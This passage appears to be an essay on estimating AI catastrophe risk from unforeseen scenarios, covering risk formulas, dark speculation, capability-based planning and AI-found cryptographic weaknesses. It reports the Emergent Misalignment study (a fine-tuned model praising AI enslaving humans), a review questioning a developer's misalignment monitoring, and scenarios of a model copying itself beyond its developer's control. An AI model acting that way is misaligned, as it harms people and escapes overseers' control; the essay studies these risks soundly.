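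Ord put unforeseen risks at one in 30 and AI at one in ten, but his unforeseen risks could come from any technology. An undescribed AI scenario might belong with them, or it might already be part of the one in ten, so the two figures don't show that undescribed scenarios make up a quarter of the danger. Ord concentrated on an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentioned a slow transfer of power to AI and deliberate misuse, and readers have disagreed about which of these his AI figure covers. He would have had to split that figure to show how much of the risk lies in undescribed scenarios.

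Ord's figures are also rough. He said that each could easily be three times too high or too low, so the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and the chance of one from AI anywhere from about 3% to 30%. Unforeseen dangers could therefore be anywhere from about 4% as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe to three times as likely. Few other people have published a number. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of extinction or permanent collapse from unknown causes at 0.1%, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure. Newer estimates, such as David Dalrymple's from January 2026, are totals for AI and don't separate out the risk from scenarios nobody has described.

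One argument that much of the risk lies in scenarios nobody has described is that the dangers that now seem worst were identified recently. Nobody was worrying about AI or engineered pathogens in 1900, and if people identify as many new dangers over the next century, today's list is missing a lot. However, people have only just begun to search for such dangers systematically. Searches turn up the most in their first years, so the pace of discovery may slow.

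Guesses like these have some use even though nobody can check them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how society should assess extreme risks, points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to base contested numbers on experts' qualitative judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason for the regulator to use some figure for undescribed dangers, but it doesn't favor Ord's figure over Pamlin and Armstrong's.

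### When the safety argument is wrong

Experts find it easier to judge an argument they can read than a danger they can't describe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) how such judgments can be turned into a figure for risk. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That is the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound, and it may not be. The full probability is

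$$R = r_{\text{sound}}\,(1-q) + r_{\text{flawed}}\,q$$

where $q$ is the chance that the argument is flawed, $r_{\text{sound}}$ is the risk of catastrophe if it is sound, and $r_{\text{flawed}}$ is the risk if it is not.

For example, an argument might put the risk at one in a million and have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the risk is one in 100. Then

$$0.000001 \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000011$$

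The total is about eleven in a million, and ten of the eleven come from the chance that the argument is flawed. Checking the argument would therefore improve the estimate more than refining the one-in-a-million figure.

The top row of the table is the example that Ord and his colleagues use. The other figures are invented.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk | Share due to the flaw |
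|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 11 in 1 million | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | About 11 in 10,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 10.04% | 0.5% |

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if they examined all of them as closely as the top journals do. Many papers contain serious mistakes that never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill someone.

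Physicists have made such mistakes when assessing risks to the whole world. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. One influential analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the chance below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the calculated risk.

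Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. The two corrected for this and still found a tiny risk, less than one in a trillion per year. So a flaw in a safety argument shows that people were too sure of its risk estimate, but the technology may still be safe.

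The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva prompted similar fears about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should handle such cases, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$. A number that small is almost irrelevant to the total risk, because the reasoning behind it could be flawed. If the chance of a flaw were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given the flaw were the same, the total risk would still be $10^{-18}$, which is $10^{22}$ times larger than Mangano's figure.

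Ord and his colleagues considered a case in which society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Geneva experiment, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. With 6.5 billion people on Earth at the time, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could justify so low a figure without a further argument.

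Only some flaws in an analysis hide a scenario nobody has described. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones, an ordinary mistake that a colleague could have caught. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out what one form of lithium in the bomb would do. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Ord and his colleagues say the designers understood the relevant theory but applied it too narrowly. By contrast, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20–40 million years old at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay produces heat, so nobody could have corrected him.

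The part of the total risk that comes from flaws therefore includes foreseeable blunders as well as surprises like Kelvin's. If an argument covers every described danger, the risk from undescribed scenarios can be no larger than that part. In the worked example, undescribed scenarios account for at most ten in a million of the total risk of eleven in a million.

If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any correction will raise the estimate. When the estimate is somewhere in the middle, a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the danger. Ord and his colleagues also consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the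 formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should accept safety reports at face value, a report's estimate of one in a billion should rise to about one in ten million.

The formula changes little for someone who already thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, as the bottom row of the table shows. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The formula matters much more when a developer argues that one particular model is safe. The science behind such arguments is young, so putting the chance of a serious flaw at one in ten seems generous to the developer. Even then, a claimed risk of one in 10,000 becomes about one in 900.

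### Counting new kinds of accident

The chance of a flaw is still a judgment. A record of past accidents allows a more mechanical estimate, which Alan Turing devised while breaking German codes in the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. If $N$ is the number of recorded incidents and $N_1$ is the number whose kind appears only once in the record, the chance that the next incident will be of an unrecorded kind is roughly

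$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose a database holds 200 AI incidents and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate is then that about 15% (30/200) of future incidents will be of kinds not yet in the database.

This works because the next real incident should be about as likely to lack a precedent as one removed at random from the database, provided that it comes from the same source as the others. The remaining 199 incidents would include nothing similar to the removed one only if it was one of the 30 one-offs, which would happen 15% of the time.

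For AI, that condition probably doesn't hold. Developers keep releasing models that can do new things, and people keep finding new uses for them, so the next 200 incidents may differ from the last 200 in ways the formula can't capture. The record of past incidents is also patchy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop worried about developers publicising their successes and not their failures. Incident reports often leave out which AI tools were involved, and it can be hard to tell whether the AI or a person was responsible.

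The estimate also depends on how incidents are sorted into kinds. If the people who run the database treat every attack on a different type of software as a new kind, most incidents will be one-offs. If they use only "misuse", "accident" and "other", there may be no one-offs, which would make the estimate zero. Lawyers have the same difficulty when judging whether a harm was foreseeable.

Even a perfect estimate of this type would measure only how often new kinds of incident occur, not how bad they are. Suppose 100 more incidents happen and 15 are of new kinds. If each does \$1 million of damage, new kinds account for 15% of the total. If one of the 15 does \$1 billion of damage instead, new kinds account for 92%. The database contains no AI catastrophes, so it gives no information about how large the 15 might be. Good–Turing could be useful to an insurer with many small claims, but not to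 a regulator mainly worried about a disaster that kills 10,000 people.

A new kind of incident can also be missing from the database even though it has been well described elsewhere. No terrorist has killed thousands of people with a pathogen designed by AI, so such an attack would be new to the database, but analysts have been writing about the possibility for years.

### Stories and prices

Carpenter and colleagues want analysts to treat such imagined events as seriously as recorded ones. They propose a process called dark speculation. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe and sends it to a separate group of underwriters, people who price risks for a living. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds these estimates to the figures for real events, publishes the result, and writes another story. In the paper's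 model, each round adds one possible catastrophe to the set that people have imagined.

The agency might be part of a government, a charity or an insurer. In one of the AI stories, a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway on a winter morning. The stories have to be specific, because nobody can price a scenario as vague as "a terrorist misuses AI". They should also include a point at which somebody could have changed the outcome, to help governments decide where to intervene.

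The process is meant to correct what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to think that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can. In simplified notation, the expected loss per year is

$$E = \lambda_O\,\xi_O + \lambda_I\,\xi_I$$

Here $\lambda$ is how many times a year an event happens, $\xi$ is the average loss when it does, and $O$ and $I$ stand for observed and imagined events. An analyst who uses only past events would leave out the imagined part, except for a fraction $\pi$ that she happens to think of anyway. Her estimate is too low by

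$$(1-\pi)\,\lambda_I\,\xi_I$$

Suppose observed events cost \$50 million a year. Underwriters think an imagined attack would happen once in 200 years and cost \$40 billion, which adds \$200 million a year and brings their total to \$250 million. An analyst who notices only a tenth of the imagined risk would estimate \$70 million, which is \$180 million less than the underwriters' total.

That comparison measures the other analyst's error against the underwriters' own figures, so it doesn't show that the underwriters are right. If the attack would really happen once in 20,000 years, the true total is \$52 million and the analyst who relied on history is closer. Carpenter and his colleagues let the underwriters misjudge losses in one part of the model, but the errors there average out to zero. Real underwriters have no past attacks to learn from and could all be wrong in the same direction.

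If everyone were too frightened, an exaggerated story could push the estimated loss past a "red line" at which a regulator would ban or delay the technology. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it. The proposal's main protection is to keep the writers and underwriters apart, so that underwriters can read the writers' terrible scenarios sceptically and give them probabilities close to zero. This works only if underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. Two groups who share the same friends and read the same books might not be independent enough.

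The process has other limits, and Carpenter and his colleagues discuss most of them. Their model assumes disasters occur independently, but one new method of attack could set off a series of disasters, and damage to the power grid could spread to the banks. Writers may favour dramatic stories or dangers from their own field. Carpenter and his colleagues suggest keeping some stories private because a misaligned AI system might read the published ones and choose something that isn't in them, but this would make it harder for analysts to learn from one another.

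The most important limit on using $E$ to judge how much remains undescribed is that it has no term for unimagined events. The paper leaves them out of the comparison because no analyst can detect them. According to the paper, someone who has worked through many stories may become overconfident and underestimate what is left, while someone who has never tried might assume that the unknown part is very large. Dark speculation could therefore shrink the undescribed share and also lead people to underestimate it.

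Two teams could roughly estimate how many scenarios nobody has described by working separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many turn up in another. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios, another lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios, which suggests that its 50 are about half of all the scenarios there are, for a total of around 100. Together, the teams have described 70, leaving about 30. But some scenarios come to mind more easily than others, so the lists would overlap more than the method assumes, and the teams would underestimate the number left. They also still wouldn't know which of the missing scenarios were likely or deadly.

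### Whether existing estimates are lower bounds

Jackson and her colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It focused mainly on the catastrophic misuse of AI, with some attention to loss of control. One of the main methods the participants considered resembles dark speculation because it breaks a scenario into steps and has experts estimate how likely and how harmful each one is.

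Nuclear engineers have used such methods since a large study of American reactors in 1975. They can list fairly completely how a reactor might fail, because they know its parts and what it is for. AI developers can't make as complete a list, because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates of AI risk may be lower bounds, since they add up only the scenarios that somebody chose to include. Such estimates can still help a government compare two precautions, but they are much less suitable for showing that a model is safe enough to release.

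The total from an incomplete list of scenarios can still be too high if experts exaggerate the dangers on the list or count the same danger under two names. The workshop identified another source of error. Most current estimates treat the steps in a scenario as independent, but a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five steps form 10 pairs and ten steps form 45, so experts who try to estimate the link between every pair soon need more numbers than anyone can supply.

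No agreed rule specifies when a set of scenarios is large enough. Jackson and her colleagues describe one systematic approach. Assessors go through what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it might affect, and ask how each could lead to harm, rather than starting with well-known stories. This may reveal dangers that nobody would have thought of unprompted, but assessors would still miss an ability that none of their categories covers.

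Testing these models against reality is harder still. An insurer can compare a flood model with a century of floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The experts suggested checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could measure in an experiment how much an AI system helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the figure in the model. They could also change one assumption at a time to see whether the model's answer changes a lot. Researchers can find wrong numbers this way, but not scenarios that the model omits.

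### Surprises about timing and surprises about kind

Another way to judge how much is missing is to look at what has surprised researchers so far. They expected some of these developments but got the date wrong, while others were not on their list.

In 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported an unexpected kind of AI failure. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave harmful advice. The problem didn't appear when the researchers repeated the training with the same code but had the users ask for it for a security class.

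Before publishing, the team tested how surprising its results were by showing AI safety researchers a long list of possible results, only some of them real, and asking how much each would surprise them. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's hostility to humans and its praise for Hitler. They didn't know which results were real, so hindsight bias should have had little effect on their answers.

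Researchers already knew that further training could weaken a model's safeguards, and writers on alignment had long warned that a model might learn the wrong lesson from its training. But they didn't expect such a narrow lesson to spread so widely. The result was foreseeable in the general sense that "training can go wrong in unintended ways", but someone choosing which tests to run would have needed a more exact description.

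Publishing the result added one danger to those already described, but did not make AI more dangerous. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, Ord makes a similar distinction about climate change. Countries reduced the risk by emitting less than people had feared. Scientists also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which lowered estimates of the extreme risk without changing the climate.

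The same talk describes a larger surprise, about which kind of AI would take the lead. When Ord was writing *The Precipice*, the leading systems played games such as Go, and developers trained them to beat an opponent who was trying to stop them. He concentrated on the danger of an agent that would likewise pursue its goals against opposition. Language models then overtook these systems. They are not agents by nature, so his scenario didn't directly apply to them, and they had been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. Ord thought the problem had changed from teaching AI about human values to making it care about them. He also expected people to build agents out of language models, and they have, which brings back part of the older danger. A surprise can therefore make AI less dangerous than people expected, at least for a while, so a forecaster who counts every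 surprise as extra risk will be too pessimistic.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. The group had already described this development in detail in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, so the update was a surprise about timing and did not identify a new danger.

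A planner can respond to that kind of surprise by doing the same work sooner, if there is time. Errors about dates can still be deadly, because a safeguard ready in 2029 can't help against a danger that arrives in 2027, even if everyone foresaw the danger.

We can't estimate a percentage from these cases, because researchers write about the results that surprise them and seldom record the ones they expected. The cases do suggest that the undescribed share depends heavily on the level of detail. Each surprise fell within a broad category that people had already discussed, such as misaligned training or rapid progress, so the share may be fairly small at that level. It is probably much larger for the specific ways in which models go wrong. A better test would be to repeat Betley's survey with a random sample of safety experiments before anyone knew the results, then count how many of the results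 the researchers had thought unlikely.

Such a test would show whether researchers can predict a danger, but they might still fail to notice one they had predicted. Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, the evaluation group, reviewed that argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

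In terms of the flawed-argument formula, METR thought that Anthropic's argument might well be unsound but that the danger would be small even if it was. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company's methods miss a serious problem. If a missed problem has a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe with today's models, the added risk is 0.03%. If that chance is 5% with a more capable model, the same weakness in the methods adds a risk of 1.5%.

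## Whether one can prepare for what one cannot predict

A regulator who knows that her list of dangers is incomplete still has a budget to spend. It seems that money can sometimes help against a danger nobody can identify, though her colleague doubted it. For example, a hospital with spare beds and its own generator can treat the victims of an accident its managers never imagined. It is less clear how much such preparation would help against AI, or how a government should choose among the things that might be useful.

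### Anticipation and resilience

The best-known case for general preparation is the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasts anticipation, which means predicting and preventing a harm, with resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. A town that expects a flood can build a wall, but the wall is useless in a fire. A fire brigade with trucks, radios and trained staff can help with both.

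Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that a strategy of anticipation requires people to know what harm is coming, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. They say a strategy of resilience requires resources with many uses, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and capable organisations.

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, explains that Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can both predict a change and be fairly sure what to do about it. If they can do only one of these, he still leans towards resilience, because a mistaken precaution may do harm and uses up money that could have made people safer elsewhere. By this test, the ignored warning called for anticipation, but the overnight ability did not, because people could neither predict it nor be fairly sure how to respond.

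Wildavsky's best argument for resilience is that people learn what is safe by trying things. He complains that regulators want "trial without error", meaning proof that a product is safe before anyone has used it, although some dangers and most benefits appear only in use. He also thinks a system as a whole stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. As evidence that this works, Wildavsky and Wildavsky point out that people in rich countries live longer, and that the American death rate from pneumonia and influenza has fallen 88% since 1900.

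Short doubts that trial and error deserves so much credit. Governments that monitored public health did a lot to reduce deaths, and monitoring is a form of anticipation. He also objects that the people who suffer from an error often did not choose the trial. This objection applies strongly to AI, because a company can try out a new model on a public that never agreed to take part.

The best argument for anticipation is that people can't recover from some errors. Short's example is industrial damage to the natural world, which may be approaching a point of no return. Wildavsky accepted the principle. He and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

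Neither strategy is much use against dangers that people can neither predict nor survive. Wildavsky's advice to "sample the unknown in small doses" may help a little. A developer could release a model to a few hundred users before releasing it to millions, and might discover an unforeseen danger while it was still small. But a model that misbehaves only once it is widely released would pass this trial too.

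### If nobody is left to recover

Resilience requires survivors. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, show what it can still contribute when extinction is possible. They divide an extinction into three stages. Something starts to do damage, the damage reaches a global scale, and then it reaches everyone. People can prevent the first stage, respond during the second, and try to make sure that somebody lives through the third. The chance of extinction is therefore

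$$P = P_{\text{start}} \times P_{\text{global}} \times P_{\text{everyone}}$$

where each of the last two probabilities assumes that the stage before it has happened. If all three are 10%, the chance of extinction is one in 1,000, and halving any of them halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three defences.

The third defence needs the least foresight. Food stores and isolated settlements might keep some people alive through a pandemic or a nuclear winter, whatever started it. They would not save the billions who had already died, so someone who wants to prevent deaths as well as extinction should spend relatively more on the first two defences.

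These defences would be much weaker against a hostile AI far more capable than people. The abilities that let it get past prevention and defeat the response would also help it find the shelters, so $P_{\text{everyone}}$ might be close to 100%. With the other two figures still at 10%, the chance of extinction would then be one in 100. Shelters make more sense for disasters in which AI plays a part but nothing is hunting the survivors, such as a war started by a false alarm from an automated system.

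Resilience can also help earlier. A country that recovers quickly from a cyberattack still has a working government to regulate the next model, whereas a country in chaos may hand more control to AI because it has no better way to keep the electricity on.

### Capability-based planning

Wildavsky's list of useful resources is too broad for a government to budget from. Wealth, for example, helps in most emergencies, but a government can't simply decide to have more of it next year. Military and homeland security planners use a more specific approach called capability-based planning, which starts from the actions a government might need to take in a crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to AI.

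Critics object to the usual practice of ranking dangers by likelihood and harm and preparing for those at the top. Britain's national risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging dangers more than two years away and those with less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. A planner can often work out what a crisis would require without knowing how likely it is. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto computers rented from a cloud company. Somebody has to notice, some agency has to take charge, and it needs the legal power to make the company shut the computers down.

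The procedure begins with a set of scenarios chosen for variety. The researchers took four kinds of crisis: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the concentration of power. For each kind they picked three features with two possible values, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether a human approved the crucial action, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This makes it harder to fill the list with whatever currently worries people. In an earlier American planning exercise, for example, 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism.

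The planner then lists capabilities, each made up of an action and a target. For instance, "contain" and "deployment" together mean cutting off a model that people are already using. The researchers listed 65 capabilities. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

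Finally, the planner applies a decision rule. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability scores a point for every scenario in which it would help at least partly without severe side effects. A stricter rule counts only the scenarios in which the capability would change the course of the crisis.

So far the team has rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and it calls the results illustrative. Most rules produced similar rankings, with mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top of almost every list. A government might therefore be able to start on these two before its ministers agree on how cautious to be. The stricter rule was the exception, with mobilising institutions decisive in only 4% of scenarios and cutting off a deployed model in 32%, more than any other capability.

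The pilot also suggests that partial preparation for a loss of control may be worth very little. Some of those scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 would work is

$$0.9^{12} \approx 28\%$$

The method is useful against undescribed scenarios only if it finds capabilities that also work outside the planner's list. Researchers could test this by hiding one kind of crisis, choosing capabilities from the other three, and checking how well they suit the hidden one. The pilot gives some reason to expect a poor fit. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, but 62% for loss of control. A planner who had considered only the first two would have relied too much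 on improvisation.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that another team would have drawn up different scenarios. They give every scenario equal weight to avoid forecasting, but adding five more cyberattacks to the list would then make defences against cyberattacks look more important. A government also can't use the method to decide when to start paying for a capability.

### Testing plans against several futures

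Scenario planning means working out how a strategy would turn out in several different futures. Convergence Analysis, an AI risk research group, recommends it because forecasts about AI have been poor. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters did only slightly better than chance. In another project, expert forecasters and specialists argued for months about the risk of extinction from AI without reaching agreement.

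A planner first picks the uncertainties that matter most to the decision. Two might be how soon AI will match people at most work (in five years, in 20, or not in the foreseeable future) and how hard alignment is (easy, moderate or very hard). Together these give nine possible futures, and the planner imagines carrying out a strategy in each. Waiting for better alignment research before writing any rules might be sensible if powerful AI is 20 years away, but reckless if it is five years away and alignment is hard.

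Easy alignment is better than hard alignment, but whether people prefer slow or fast progress may depend on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, they might prefer fast progress because they would get the benefits sooner, even though slow progress may seem safer when considered alone.

The number of futures grows quickly, however, as uncertainties are added. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law whose uncertainties had 486 combinations. The researchers examined almost every uncertainty separately instead. Another study had 14 uncertainties and more than 15 million combinations. The researchers used expert forecasts to reduce them to four, although scenario planning was meant to avoid relying on forecasts. Planners also need forecasts to choose between two strategies that each work in a different half of the futures.

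Robust decision making uses computers to test plans against larger numbers of futures. Robert Lempert and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set it out in 2003. Analysts simulate a plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and run the simulations again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

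For example, a government might plan to stop a dangerous model by telephoning every data centre in the country. If simulations show that the plan fails mostly when copies of the model are already abroad or the telephone network is down, the government can sign agreements with foreign data centres and set up a second communication system. The next round might show that the plan now fails mainly when nobody detects the problem for several hours, so the government would work on detection next. It can also decide in advance which signs should lead it to revise the plan, such as a model copying itself in a test.

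A simulation can vary only what its designers put into it. If an AI model could do harm without using a data centre, none of the thousands of simulated futures would show it. Still, the second communication system might be useful in that case too, because officials would need to talk to one another in almost any emergency.

### Three measures and four scenarios

An invented example shows how much the choice depends on the decision rule. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of three measures. Access limits would let only approved organisations use the most powerful models. Pathogen screening would make laboratories check orders for dangerous genetic material. Emergency capacity would fund fast shutdown procedures, hospital reserves and regular drills. With none of these measures, each scenario would kill 10,000 people.

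| Deaths if the scenario happens | Terrorists use AI to spread a pathogen | A model escapes its developer's control | A small group uses AI to seize power | Undescribed scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | 2,000 | 3,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| Pathogen screening | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Emergency capacity | 7,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |

Access limits make the seizure of power deadlier because fewer people can then use the best models. The figures in the last column are the hardest to justify. The example assumes that emergency capacity would save 2,000 people in an undescribed scenario, slightly fewer than the average for the three described ones. It also assumes that the other two measures would save nobody there.

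| Rule | Access limits | Pathogen screening | Emergency capacity | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average, with all four scenarios equally likely | 7,250 | 7,625 | 7,750 | Access limits |
| Lowest average, with a 70% chance of the pathogen and 10% for each of the others | 4,100 | 3,350 | 7,300 | Pathogen screening |
| Lowest death toll in the worst case (minimax) | 14,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | Emergency capacity |
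| Smallest maximum shortfall from the best measure (minimax regret) | 5,000 | 7,000 | 6,500 | Access limits |
| Most scenarios with no more than 8,000 deaths | 2 | 1 | 3 | Emergency capacity |

A regulator who trusts her forecast of a pathogen attack should choose screening, which is the best measure for that scenario but does nothing in the others. The last rule is the closest to robust decision making, and it leads to emergency capacity, which is not the best measure for either of the two scenarios people write about most.

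That result depends on the undescribed scenario. If the regulator deletes the last column, access limits and emergency capacity each keep deaths to 8,000 or fewer in two scenarios out of three, so they tie. The result also depends on how many deaths she counts as acceptable. If she can't accept more than 5,000, emergency capacity fails in every scenario and access limits do better. Robust decision making doesn't specify where to set that threshold, and people who prefer different measures will probably want different thresholds.

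### A surprise in cryptography

A recent discovery about computer security offers a test of preparation. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common older methods. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA.

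Fortunately, replacements already existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had spent years choosing "post-quantum" standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the older methods if anyone built one large enough. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses don't affect the new standards, which use different mathematics. The two companies had expected to move their own systems to these standards over several years, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

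People who had prepared for quantum computers were therefore partly prepared for an AI discovery too. This was partly luck, since the weaknesses could have been in the new mathematics, but it also shows the value of a second method that rests on different assumptions. The US National Security Agency (NSA) drew a similar lesson. Its advice stressed that being able to replace a method matters as much as the method's strength, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

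The case is weaker evidence about scenarios nobody has described. Cryptographers have always known that somebody might find a mathematical shortcut for breaking their codes, so only the timing and details of the discovery were a surprise.

The preparation was also incomplete. Earlier in 2026, a presidential order had brought forward the deadline for US government agencies to switch encryption, from 2035 to 2030, but that is still years away. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. An organisation that switches in 2027 can't protect a message that a spy copied in 2025. Resilience helps little once a secret has been stolen, because nobody can make it secret again.

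HAWK was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, but that did not guarantee its safety from AI. It was a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in the kind of mathematics HAWK uses.

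The attack cut HAWK's effective key size in half. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to break a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as strong as its designers had intended, and short keys were one of its attractions. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

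No one was relying on HAWK yet, so its failure did little harm. NIST invites experts to attack each candidate before anyone depends on it. An earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be so weak that a laptop could break it in an hour. The competition combines Wildavsky's two strategies, because it prevents disasters by letting designs fail when failure does little harm.

AI developers would find it harder to copy this. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys. A safety test rarely gives such a clear answer. Even in cryptography, checking can be slow. Claude took a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of another cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. If AI systems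 find problems faster than people can check them, even a government with plenty of money may respond too slowly.

The standards that NIST has adopted may not be safe forever. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a new quantum method for attacking the lattice mathematics behind two of them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the method doesn't break these standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptography experts, adds that the method needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical, but the group expects people to improve it.

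CIRG recommends continuing the switch but making each method easy to replace. It also encourages hybrids, which protect data with two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had a 5% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. If the same advance in AI would break both, it could be as high as 5%. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because people were already changing their systems. He made an exception for the possibility that AI will undermine all the hard problems on which cryptography depends.

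### Prepared countries and Covid-19

Covid-19 gave researchers a chance to check whether countries with better general preparation do better in a real emergency. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second, but both later lost a larger share of their people to Covid-19 than many countries with lower scores.

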